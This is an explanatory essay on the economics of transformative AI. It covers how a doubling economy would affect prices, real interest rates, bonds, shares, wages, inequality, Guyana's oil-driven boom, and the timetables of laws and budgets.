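A central bank could instead let prices halve every year. Statement repeats the usual objection that people put off buying things when they expect lower prices, which weakens demand and pushes prices down further. People have bought computers for decades despite falling prices, so mild deflation caused by better technology may do little harm. But if prices fell 50 percent a year, the purchasing power of idle cash would double annually. Nobody would want to invest in a machine that returned less than idle cash, and spending could collapse.

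Wages fixed in money would buy twice as much each year. An employer could afford this if its workers each produced twice as much, or if it could keep charging the same price, like the barbershop in the first example. An employer whose prices halved while its workers produced no more would have to cut their pay or dismiss them, and employers find it very hard to cut money wages.

Debts fixed in money would grow in the same way. A $300,000 mortgage is worth ten cars at $30,000 each, but 320 cars after their price has halved five times. The barber could still repay it with 10,000 haircuts. A car factory that had borrowed $10 million and kept making the same number of cars would have serious trouble repaying it, because after five years its revenue would have fallen to 1/32 of what it was.

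Keeping average inflation at 2 percent would only partly solve the factory's problem. In the example with cars and haircuts, car prices would still fall by 28 percent a year, and after five years the factory's revenue would have fallen by about 80 percent. Lenders would probably want their money back within a year or two, before newer factories drove prices down too far.

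## Interest rates, debts and asset values

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them a high real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation). If consumption doubled every year, the standard equation implies a real rate of 70 percent a year or more, compared with about 3 percent on ten-year US government bonds in late 2026. At 70 percent, a fixed sum due in ten years would be worth almost nothing now.

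### Why fast growth raises real interest rates

Economists usually describe how much a person values a little extra consumption at time t as

exp(−pt) × C^(−c)

Here C is consumption per head, p is impatience, and c is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when c is 1 and a quarter as much when c is 2.

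When consumption per head grows at a continuous rate g, this value falls at the rate p + c × g. A loan is worth making only if its real interest rate, r, makes up for the fall. At a higher rate people would spend less now and lend more, and at a lower rate they would try to borrow. The rate therefore settles at

r = p + c × g

Solving the savings formula from Binder's calculation for the interest rate gives r = p + cg. If consumption doubles every year, g is 0.69. With p at 1 percent, r is about 70 percent when c is 1 and about 140 percent when c is 2.

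| Annual growth of consumption per head | Real rate if c = 1 | Real rate if c = 2 | Value today of $1 million due in ten years, if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | $742,000 |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | $349,000 |
| 30% | 27% | 53% | $66,000 |
| 100% | 70% | 140% | $880 |
| 300% | 140% | 278% | 86 cents |

The interest rates in the table are continuous, so money lent at 70 percent slightly more than doubles in a year.

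Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*). People who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save, which has the same effect as greater impatience. An early version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond yields, shows that asset prices cannot be used to tell "doom" from "bliss" in its model, because owning a bond no longer matters in either case.

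Borrowers could afford high interest rates if machines were productive enough. Nobody would lend at 5 percent if they could instead buy a machine that earned back its price within a year and kept working. Companies would compete for loans to buy more machines, pushing the interest rate up until it was close to the return on a new machine. That return is lower if machine prices are falling. If a machine earns 70 percent of its price in a year but then sells for half of what it cost, its owner has made only 20 percent.

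Production and saving together determine how fast the economy grows. If machines return 70 percent a year and c is 1, people reinvest enough for consumption to double every year. If c is 2, they consume more now, so consumption doubles only every two years.

### When rates would rise less

The equation uses the growth of consumption, which can be much slower than the growth of machines. In the earlier case where machines replace workers only in the industries that make capital goods, capital grows by 30 percent a year and consumption by 10 percent. With c at 1, the real interest rate is 11 percent. Machine owners earn 31 percent a year measured in machines, but machines lose 20 percent of their value a year relative to the things people consume.

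Extra consumption might also keep its value as people get richer. Chow and colleagues mention models in which people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so an extra dollar doesn't become less valuable when everyone gets richer. In a model by Philip Trammell, new products keep arriving that people want just as much as the old ones. Expected growth has no effect on the real interest rate in either case.

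Most people might not share in the growth at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. People who own few shares and expect to lose their wages would want to save more in safe bonds. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In an earlier paper by Maresca, interest rates rose as high as 16 percent. According to Blockworks, he thinks the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

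Uncertainty about growth matters even in the simple equation. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that consumption will double every year for the next decade, and otherwise expect 2 percent annual growth. With c at 1, a ten-year bond would yield about 4 percent after inflation instead of 3. The bond is nearly worthless to them in the fast case, so they pay about 90 percent of its ordinary price. Spread over ten years, that discount adds only about one percentage point to the annual yield. Even a 50 percent chance would raise the yield only to about 10 percent.

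### Bonds, mortgages and pensions

Most bonds pay a fixed amount each year and repay the loan at the end. When new loans pay more, the price of an old bond falls until a buyer would earn the new rate on it. The table shows the price of a $100 bond that pays $5 a year.

| Market interest rate (annual) | Due in 1 year | Due in 10 years | Due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
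| 10% | $95 | $69 | $53 |
| 30% | $81 | $23 | $17 |
| 100% | $53 | $5 | $5 |

Someone who keeps the bond until it is due still receives every payment, but earns 5 percent while other people double their money each year. Inflation-linked bonds don't prevent this loss, because their payments rise with prices rather than with real interest rates. A government that had borrowed at long fixed rates would gain what its bondholders lost, though it would have to refinance other debts at the new rates.

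Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages would gain in the same way. A 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6 percent costs about $1,800 a month. If savings accounts paid 100 percent a year, the interest on about $30,000 would cover every payment. The bank would lose heavily, since it would have to pay its depositors far more than the mortgage earned. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after a much smaller rise in rates cut the value of its bonds. Homeowners with variable rates could owe as much interest in a year as the loan itself, and would be in serious trouble unless their incomes also grew quickly.

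Pension promises would become very cheap to fund. At a continuously compounded real interest rate of 70 percent, a fund that owed $1 million in ten years, adjusted for inflation, would need only about $900 now. A fund that already held long-term bonds to match its promises would neither gain nor lose much, because the present values of the bonds and the promises would fall together. Its pensioners would get what they were promised, but they would fall far behind anyone whose income grew with the economy.

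These gains and losses assume that the central bank keeps inflation low and positive. The interest rate a bank advertises is roughly the real rate plus inflation. If output doubled and prices halved every year, inflation would be −69 percent as a continuous rate. With a real rate of 70 percent, the advertised rate would be only about 1 percent, even in the middle of a boom. The old bond in the table would be worth more than $100, and the homeowner would no longer gain.

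### Buildings, shares and land

For something that pays its owner an income forever, a simple formula gives the price:

price = yearly income / (r − n)

where n is the continuous growth rate of the income. A building that earns a steady $1 million a year after inflation is worth about $33 million at a real rate of 3 percent, but only $1.4 million at 70 percent. Nobody would put up a new one unless it could repay its cost in about 17 months. Projects that take a long time to build would be even harder to justify. If a tunnel took ten years, each dollar spent at the start would have to bring in about $1,100 by the time it opened.

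Shares are different because profits can grow. If a company's payments to its shareholders grow as fast as consumption, n equals g, and the equation for the interest rate gives

r − n = p + (c − 1) × g

When c is 1, faster profit growth and heavier discounting cancel out, so a share costs 100 times its yearly payment at any growth rate. When c is above 1, the discounting outweighs the profit growth, so faster growth lowers share prices. With c at 2, a share costs about 34 times its yearly payment if the economy grows by 2 percent a year, but only 1.4 times if it doubles every year. When c is below 1, faster growth raises share prices. As growth rises, the formula soon gives an infinite price, which only means that investors can't expect such growth to last forever.

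The price wouldn't stay low for long. In the example with c at 2, it falls by about 96 percent at first, but because payments double every year, it would return to its old level in less than five years.

Economists disagree about the value of c. As Chow and colleagues note, papers on asset prices usually assume it is below 1, while papers on the wider economy often assume it is above 1. An estimate based on how people choose mortgages implies a value of about 10. If c is that high, news of faster growth would make share prices fall sharply.

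If profits rose from a third of national income to nearly all of it, shareholders would gain even if future profits were discounted more heavily. But today's shareholders might miss out because new companies might earn most of the profits, as investors in early car makers found. In 2023, Chow and colleagues added that a government might take over a company with such powerful technology, and that OpenAI had committed to capping its profits.

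The same formula gives the price of land, with rent in place of profit. If rent grows as fast as total spending, land prices behave like share prices. If rent grows more slowly, discounting lowers land prices more. Suppose c is 1, consumption doubles every year and rent grows at half the continuous rate of spending, or 41 percent a year. Land would then cost less than three years' rent, compared with 50 years' rent in an economy growing by 2 percent a year where rent also grew at half the rate of spending. The price of land would rise quickly afterwards, but someone who had borrowed to buy it just before the change might not keep it long enough to benefit.

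### What bond yields imply about expected growth

In early December 2026, ten-year US inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) yielded 2.95 percent above inflation (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). With impatience at 1 percent and c at 1, that matches growth in consumption per head of just under 2 percent a year, about the long-run US average. If the bonds would otherwise have yielded 2 percent, the remaining 0.95 percentage points would match about a 9 percent chance that the economy doubles every year for the next decade. A boom that began late in the decade would affect the yield much less, so investors could think one fairly likely even if ten-year yields had barely risen.

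Rates for longer periods are therefore more informative. In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI would not transform the economy for decades or financial markets were badly wrong.

Their later paper tests whether real rates follow expected growth. It uses yields on inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and adjusts for the risk that governments won't repay. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real yields on these bonds were about 0.6 points higher. Comparing changes over time gives an average estimate of 0.53 for c. At that value, if the economy doubled every year, the real rate would be 38 percent instead of 70 percent.

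This is evidence of the direction of the effect, but it gives little indication of its size in a boom. The forecasts in the data rarely changed by more than half a point between surveys, and expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the differences in yields. In the larger sample, which includes many poorer countries, it explained only about 1 percent. Other researchers, using different measures of real rates, have found a weak or even negative relationship between real rates and growth.

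Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with the growth that followed. The pattern implied that a US real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 would be followed by GDP growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade, though they call this taking the results "far too seriously". Extending the same relationship to a yield of 2.95 percent gives growth of about 4 percent a year, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline and far below a doubling every year.

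### Why yields rose in 2026

Long-term interest rates have risen a lot this year. The yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from 4.63 percent in late February to 5.66 percent in early October, then fell to 5.30 percent by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain much of it.

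Expectations of faster growth might be raising long-term interest rates. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations. A fifth of the increase in 30-year yields between February and October would be 0.2 percentage points. ING considers inflation and government deficits more important.

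AI could also raise interest rates without making anyone expect to be richer. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in real yields across major economies to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and governments. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete for the same savings whether or not the data centres pay off. Present yields are not extraordinary either. Ten-year TIPS yielded more than 4 percent in early 2000, and growth over the next decade was ordinary.

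### How yields respond to new AI models

Comparing yields just before and after AI news helps to separate its effect from that of deficits and wars. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple equation, they should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

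Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The site's forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases, and these releases account for most of the fall in yields. To check for coincidence, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates. Yields rarely fell as much around the random dates as around the real ones, particularly within 15 trading days of a release. Over 30 trading days, the fall across all releases could be chance, but the fall around the good-news releases is still unlikely to be.

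In a simple model with c set to 2, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points for all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One, from Maresca, is that people who expect to lose from AI buy more bonds. Another is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save most of what they gain.

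Faster growth would also make US government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation for the fall in yields. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes about half of the fall to a decline in the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. So the releases seem to affect what investors are willing to pay for bonds, but we can't tell from the yields whether investors expect faster growth.

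### What AI investment implies

Companies' spending suggests a more optimistic outlook. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. In their figures, it reaches $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold for this investment just to break even.

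That one boom would add about 5 percent to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years. If both happened, the gain would be 58 percent. They chose those odds because they represent the greatest uncertainty, so the 58 percent figure is a scenario rather than an estimate inferred from the spending.

Their model again shows that the safe interest rate may be a poor guide to the prospect of very fast growth. The model allows for very large booms, but the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point because investors are so unsure whether the booms will come. The extra return investors require on shares rises by up to about 3 points.

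The spending shows at most what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and say that if the boom never comes, the current spending will be "the largest capital misallocation in history". Storm (2026), in *Russell’s Teapot*, argues that the spending is already a bubble near its end, because AI tools will raise productivity too little to pay for it.

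### Whether investors could be wrong

The managers spending this money expect more from AI than bond yields seem to imply. One possible explanation is that bond yields are a poor measure of expected growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" isn't really one thing, so faster growth from AI need not raise interest rates as the equation predicts. One example is the earlier case of new products that people want just as much as the old ones. This is a good reason not to treat a low real rate as proof that growth will stay slow.

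Bond investors may also have failed to think about very fast growth. The usual reply is that anyone who had thought about it could profit from their mistake. An investor who expected the economy to double every year could borrow for 30 years at a fixed 6 percent and buy assets that would gain from the boom. Chow and colleagues add that most consumers could be short-sighted without affecting the result, as long as professional investors were not.

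But the bet pays best when everyone is already rich and extra money matters least, and it pays nothing if AI kills everyone. The investor may also have to pay interest for years while waiting. Still, the bet could pay off well before growth speeds up, because real rates would jump as soon as other investors expected faster growth.

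## Wages, ownership and daily life

An economy can double without making most households richer. People share in growth through their pay, what they own, or money and services from the government. Most working-age people now depend mainly on pay, which keeps up with output only while production requires their work.

### What machines do to pay

If every operation needs a surgeon, cheaper scanners make surgeons more valuable, and hospitals bid up their pay. But if a machine that costs $5 an hour to own and run can operate just as well, no hospital has to pay a surgeon more than $5 an hour. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of the present wage, which would hold the pay of someone who now earns $30 an hour to about $2.40. That might not be enough to pay rent, but it would buy more than $2.40 does now because goods made by machines would be cheaper.

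*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the change from the first situation to the second. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. The model divides work into small tasks, and machines take over the simplest first. Once a task is automated, a unit of capital does as much of it as a worker. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5), and workers can move freely between them.

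| Scenario | How fast machines take over | Output and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Both grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year; pay rises slightly, then collapses before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner; pay collapses after about 3 years |
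| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long, slow remainder | Pay collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

Pay can collapse while people still have tasks that only they can do. With the model's starting values, machines can do 61 percent of tasks at first. If the capital stock didn't grow, pay would hit its floor, a fall of almost two thirds, once machines could do 82 percent. The other 18 percent wouldn't occupy everyone, so some people would have to compete with machines. Because anyone can change jobs, everyone's pay would fall to the same level.

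Investment pushes pay back up, because more machines make the remaining human tasks scarce again. In this model, long-run pay grows fastest, at 18 percent a year, if machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over 15 percent, pay grows by only 6 percent a year, and if they take over more than 18 percent, pay falls to the floor. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks in US business each year since 1950, so automation could speed up a great deal before it hurt workers as a group.

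That result depends on capital being able to grow without limit. When Korinek and Suh add a natural resource that earns 10 percent of income, pay peaks after about ten years and falls to the machines' level after 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. The basic model also leaves out differences in workers' skills. In a version that includes them, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's work loses its value.

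Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about total pay. He assumes that computers can eventually do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Machines take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People may keep jobs in hospitality or live performance, because automating those would waste computing power. In both kinds of work, nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computers. Output grows with computing power but pay doesn't, so labour's share of income falls toward zero.

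Labour's share of income could take a while to shrink. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. If a brain performs 10^15, eight billion people have about 8,000 times as much. Computing capacity would have to double 13 times before his formula limited labour to half of all income, and ten more times before it limited labour to 0.1 percent.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they didn't, some workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But his proof assumes that workers start with no computers and need nothing else that is scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with machines, which become more expensive to use as automation creates other uses for them. The workers' pay falls to exactly what they could produce without machines, so the two results are compatible.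 Real workers also rely on land, buildings and equipment that mostly belong to someone else, so Restrepo's proof does little to guarantee present living standards. He acknowledges that other scarce resources weaken it, but expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful.

Some workers can lose even if total pay rises. In Restrepo's model, machines take over an occupation gradually when computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful and a lack of new software is holding automation back, pay in the occupation can drop suddenly.

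Wages would stay higher if customers insisted on being served by people. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans. Restrepo doubts that people would insist for long. He asks whether parents would really refuse a sick child a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Neither Korinek and Suh nor Restrepo has measured how many jobs people would protect, and that number could matter more than anything else in the models.

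### Wealth multiples and wealth shares

Suppose an economy doubles every year and someone's $10,000 investment grows at the same rate. After ten years, the investment is worth about $10 million at constant prices. It buys a thousand times as many manufactured goods, or more if they have become relatively cheaper. But everyone else who invested also has a thousand times as much, so the investor's share of all wealth hasn't changed. If 1,000 families with $10,000 each were bidding for 1,000 seaside plots at the start, they will bid $10 million each for the same plots ten years later.

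The table compares that investor with others. Everyone reinvests all their returns and nobody pays tax.

| Household | Wealth after ten years | Compared with the first saver |
|---|---|---|
| Invests $10,000 now and earns 100% a year | $10.2 million | |
| Invests $10,000 now and earns 90% a year | $6.1 million | 60% |
| Invests $10,000 three years from now and earns 100% a year | $1.3 million | 13% |
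| Never invests | Nothing | Nothing |

Earning a return one-tenth lower costs the second household 40 percent of its final wealth. If investments returned 5 percent a year, earning 4.5 percent instead would reduce final wealth by less than 5 percent over the same ten years. Late savers can hardly ever catch up. Someone who starts one year late and invests $10,000 every year for ten years ends up with $10.23 million, slightly less than the $10.24 million of someone who invested $10,000 once at the start.

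A household whose pay stayed at $50,000 could still buy everything it buys now, as long as its rent didn't rise. But if $50,000 was the average income at the start, it would be about a thousandth of the average after ten years.

These examples assume that an ordinary saver can earn the same return as the economy as a whole. But many people's savings are in their homes. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that home equity won't benefit from the productivity gains of automation, according to TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026). That may be true of the building, but the value of the land under it could grow as fast as the economy. Owners would have to sell or borrow to spend that gain, and if they sold, they would still need somewhere to live.

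### Trammell and Patel on inequality

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past but will be right about the future. In the past, tools and machines needed workers to use them, so saving by the rich raised wages and lowered the return on capital. If machines can do all the work, more capital no longer has either effect, and the families that save most hold a growing share of wealth.

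Suppose two families start with equal wealth and capital returns 100 percent a year. One family reinvests 90 percent of its returns and the other reinvests 70 percent. After ten years the first family is three times as rich as the second. At a return of 5 percent, it would be only 10 percent richer. Summarizing the essay, Patel extends this reasoning to a future with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

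In a later Forethought interview, *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses why inheritance would matter much more and why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones once cheap labour no longer helps them attract factories. He also thinks private investment returns, which most of the public can't share in, are already concentrating wealth.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that only a worldwide tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. He says it is easy to lose track of the separate questions involved, such as how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear can greatly affect how much income people have left to use. For example, if machine owners receive 90 percent of output but half of all output goes to replacing worn-out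 machines, the owners have only 40 percent left to spend or reinvest. Workers' 10 percent is then a fifth of what remains after replacement.

According to TBPN Digest, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether inequality would matter if robots could produce whatever anyone wants. He also says people dwell on what others have even amid plenty. Apart from envy, inequality matters because shares of wealth determine who gets land and other things in fixed supply, and can determine who has political influence.

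Trammell and Patel's mechanism is sound if machines replace all labour and nobody redistributes the gains, but the size of its effect depends on how long fast growth lasts. If the Earth has room for only about eight more doublings, the more patient family would pull ahead 2.4-fold while the economy doubled every year, and the gap would then widen more slowly. Over that period, who owned shares at the start would probably matter more than how much people saved.

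### Guyana since 2020

Guyana, a small South American country that began producing oil at the end of 2019, is the closest real example of such growth. Its real GDP grew by an average of 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), and so roughly tripled in three years. Growth slowed in 2025. The World Bank's *Guyana* estimates it at 15 percent, while the IMF's estimate is more than 19 percent, as reported in Ignite News' *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana’s economy, IMF says* (2026). Growth rose again to 33.3 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the president, as reported in Ruiz's *Guyana Economy Grew 33.3% in First Half of 2026, Ali Says* (2026).

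Most Guyanese have not become richer at anything like that pace. The table gives the IMF's figures for 2024.

| | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | 43.6% |
| Oil production and related output | 57.7% |
| Rest of the economy | 13.1% |
| Salaries, before inflation | Low double digits |
| Consumer prices | 2.9% |
| House prices | No official index |
| Household incomes and poverty | No survey since 2019 |

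Pay rose roughly in line with the part of the economy where most people work. GDP per head was about $31,000, but only about $10,800 without oil. Much of the oil money goes to foreign companies to cover their costs and as profit, and government revenue was only 15 percent of GDP. GDP per head is also uncertain because population estimates differ. The IMF's country page gives 1.02 million people, while the World Bank gives 0.8 million. Using the higher estimate, GDP per head in 2025 would be about $25,800 instead of $31,600.

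Guyana's government has shared some of the oil money. It raised pensions, made university free and announced a one-off payment of about $480 to every adult, which is less than 2 percent of GDP per head. Public investment reached 36 percent of non-oil GDP in 2024, and the government has also borrowed for roads and schools, according to Jamaica Observer's *Guyana, one of the fastest-growing economies worldwide* (2026). Unemployment has halved since 2021, according to Santos's *Guyana debt burden falls* (2026). IMF staff think transfers have reduced poverty, but without a new survey nobody can say by how much. Food prices rose 6.6 percent in 2025, nearly twice as fast as overall prices, which hurts poor families most.

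Guyana resembles an automated economy in that a few workers and a lot of equipment produce most of the output, and the owners and the government receive most of the income. It also shows that very fast growth doesn't have to cause high inflation. But Guyana could import cars, food and machinery from a world that was growing slowly. If the whole world grew that fast, there would be no slower economy to import from. And because oil didn't replace Guyanese workers, employers ran short of them and had to pay more. Full automation would remove that pressure, so wages could do much worse than they have in Guyana.

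### Daily life after one, three and ten doublings

Nobody has lived through growth like this across a whole economy, so any picture of daily life is mostly conjecture, with some arithmetic behind it. A household that spends $50,000 a year, and whose income keeps pace with output, could spend $100,000 after one doubling and $400,000 after three. Households that spend such sums today buy newer cars, larger homes, more travel and private schooling. But a family on $400,000 can hire a nanny today because the nanny earns far less. If everyone were eight times as rich, most families would need a robot nanny or have to pay a human one eight times as much.

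The change would be greatest for the poor, if they shared in the growth. World output is now about $14,000 per person. Three doublings would raise it to about $112,000, more than the current US level of about $90,000.

After ten doublings the household could spend $51 million a year. Its members couldn't eat a thousand times as much, and someone awake for 16 hours a day has only about 5,800 hours a year to enjoy what they buy. Spending per waking hour would rise from less than $9 to almost $9,000. The household might spend the money on goods made to order, medical treatment designed for one patient, or huge amounts of computing. The extra spending couldn't all be on more physical goods, because ten doublings of energy use would exceed what solar panels covering all the Earth's land could supply.

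Possessions could go out of date quickly. When production doubles every year, half of everything ever made is less than a year old. A five-year-old car would be five doublings old, equivalent to about 115 years of growth at today's pace. It might not seem that old if factories had only made more cars to the same design. But if automated research were driving growth, a car could be obsolete within months, and people might prefer to rent one. A four-year degree would span four doublings, so students could easily graduate into an occupation that machines had already taken over.

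People with enough income and no job might spend more time with their families, study, play sport or compete for status. Many retired people fill their days without paid work, but most of them had careers first. Restrepo worries that people would lose the recognition they get from working. The economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but it would hardly change if they stopped in the world with AGI that he describes.

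Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in unusual detail a society whose economy doubles every month or so. People have learned to copy human brains into computers, and the copies, called ems, do nearly all the work. Competition drives the ems' wages down to about what it costs to run them, and humans have to live on their investments. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a month feels to it like more than 80 years, and its world seems to change no faster than ours does to us. Hanson applies ordinary economics to these assumptions, but the assumptions are conjecture, since nobody knows how to copy a human brain.

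Some parts of life would hardly change. Pregnancy would still take nine months, and a child born when output began doubling every year would be only ten when the economy was a thousand times larger. People would still need to sleep and would have time for only so many friends, and only one family could live in the house closest to the beach.

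## Laws, budgets and the balance of power between states

Governments work to timetables that suit an economy growing by a few percent a year. World output now grows by about 13 percent during a four-year presidential term. If it doubled every six months, it would double eight times in one term, a 256-fold increase. The Earth may have room for only about eight doublings, so one government could be in office for nearly the whole expansion.

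### Official timetables counted in doublings

The table shows how much output would grow in the time some real processes take. Large US projects that need federal approval often have to pass an environmental review first. The times for these reviews are from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

| Process | Length | Growth at 3.1% a year | Growth if output doubles every year | Growth if output doubles every 6 months |
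|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler US environmental review of a transport project | 9.6 months | 2% | 1.7-fold | 3-fold (1.6 doublings) |
| Full US environmental review | 2.2 years | 7% | 4.6-fold | 21-fold (4.4 doublings) |
| US federal budget, from first plans to the end of the budget year | 2.5 years | 8% | 5.7-fold | 32-fold (5 doublings) |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 11% | 10-fold | 97-fold (6.6 doublings) |
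| Presidential term | 4 years | 13% | 16-fold | 256-fold (8 doublings) |
| US competition case against Google's search business, from filing to the ruling on remedies | 4.9 years | 16% | 30-fold | 890-fold (9.8 doublings) |
| Negotiation of the UN Law of the Sea treaty | 9 years | 32% | 512-fold | 260,000-fold (18 doublings) |

Governments can speed these processes up, but so far they have done so slowly. The median full environmental review took 3.6 years in 2019 and 2.2 years in 2024. At that rate, the median time halves about every seven years.

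A company can apply for a permit two years before it needs one, so the wait alone doesn't have to stop growth. The number of permits officials can approve matters more. If output doubled every year and new factories kept pace, officials would have to approve 4.6 times as many permits a year after 2.2 years. If they could never approve more than 100 a year, the economy would gain only 100 factories a year, however many the machines could build, and its percentage growth rate would fall every year.

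*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes slow rulemaking in the United States to the many analyses and outside reviews that agencies must complete. It argues that by the time a rule is finished, the conditions it was written for may no longer exist. Officials also need time to find out what is happening. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) warns that robots could spread faster than governments can observe and understand their effects.

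MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the technological and political changes of the last hundred years happening in ten. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not speed up to match, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the change to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

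### Rules that would stop working

Many rules contain a number that officials chose with slow growth in mind. US income tax brackets have moved with consumer prices since 1985, so inflation alone doesn't push taxpayers into higher brackets, but real growth can. In 2026 the top rate applies to a single person's taxable income above $640,600. If everyone's real income doubled every year, someone who started with $50,000 would pass that level in less than four years, while being no richer relative to other people.

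Benefits that rise only with prices would fall behind incomes. After three doublings of average real income, a pension would be worth an eighth as much relative to the average income as it was at the start.

Growth might not make budgets easier to balance if it shifts income from labour to capital, which many countries tax less heavily. Suppose a government takes 40 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 30 percent, revenue falls from 32 to 26 percent of output. But if output also doubles, revenue still rises by more than 60 percent. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues similarly that growth from AI could pay for better public services without higher tax rates.

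Whether growth would bring in enough revenue to pay for public services depends on how much people expect from them. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, automation makes the EU economy 12 percent larger. If health care, education and other services expand as much as people want, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of output. If governments provide only what they do now, it falls by 1.5 percent of output. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. A 12 percent gain is only about a sixth of a doubling, so these figures can't show what would happen in a much faster expansion.

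Limits on public debt also depend on growth. EU rules cap deficits at 3 percent of GDP and debt at 60 percent. These limits are consistent if GDP in money terms grows by about 5 percent a year, because a government that runs a 3 percent deficit every year then ends up with debt of about 60 percent of GDP. If output doubled every year with 2 percent inflation, the same deficits would lead to debt of only about 6 percent of GDP.

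New loans would be expensive, which weakens that apparent reason to borrow. Under the earlier equation for interest rates, with impatience at 1 percent and c at 1, debt that a government kept refinancing would grow slightly faster than the economy. With c at 2, the debt would double each year relative to output unless taxes paid for some of the interest. About a third of the US government's marketable debt comes due within a year, so the government would soon be paying the new rates on that share.

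Other rules would fail in their own ways:

- **Multi-year budgets.** The EU plans its spending seven years ahead. If output doubled every year, a fixed sum worth 1 percent of output in the first year would be worth less than 0.02 percent in the seventh.
- **Regulated prices.** Britain's energy regulator sets the revenue of grid companies for about five years at a time. If it allowed them a 5 percent return while other investments earned 70 percent, nobody would want to expand the grid.
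- **Long contracts.** If market rents doubled every year, a tenant with a fixed ten-year lease would end up paying about a thousandth of the market rent.
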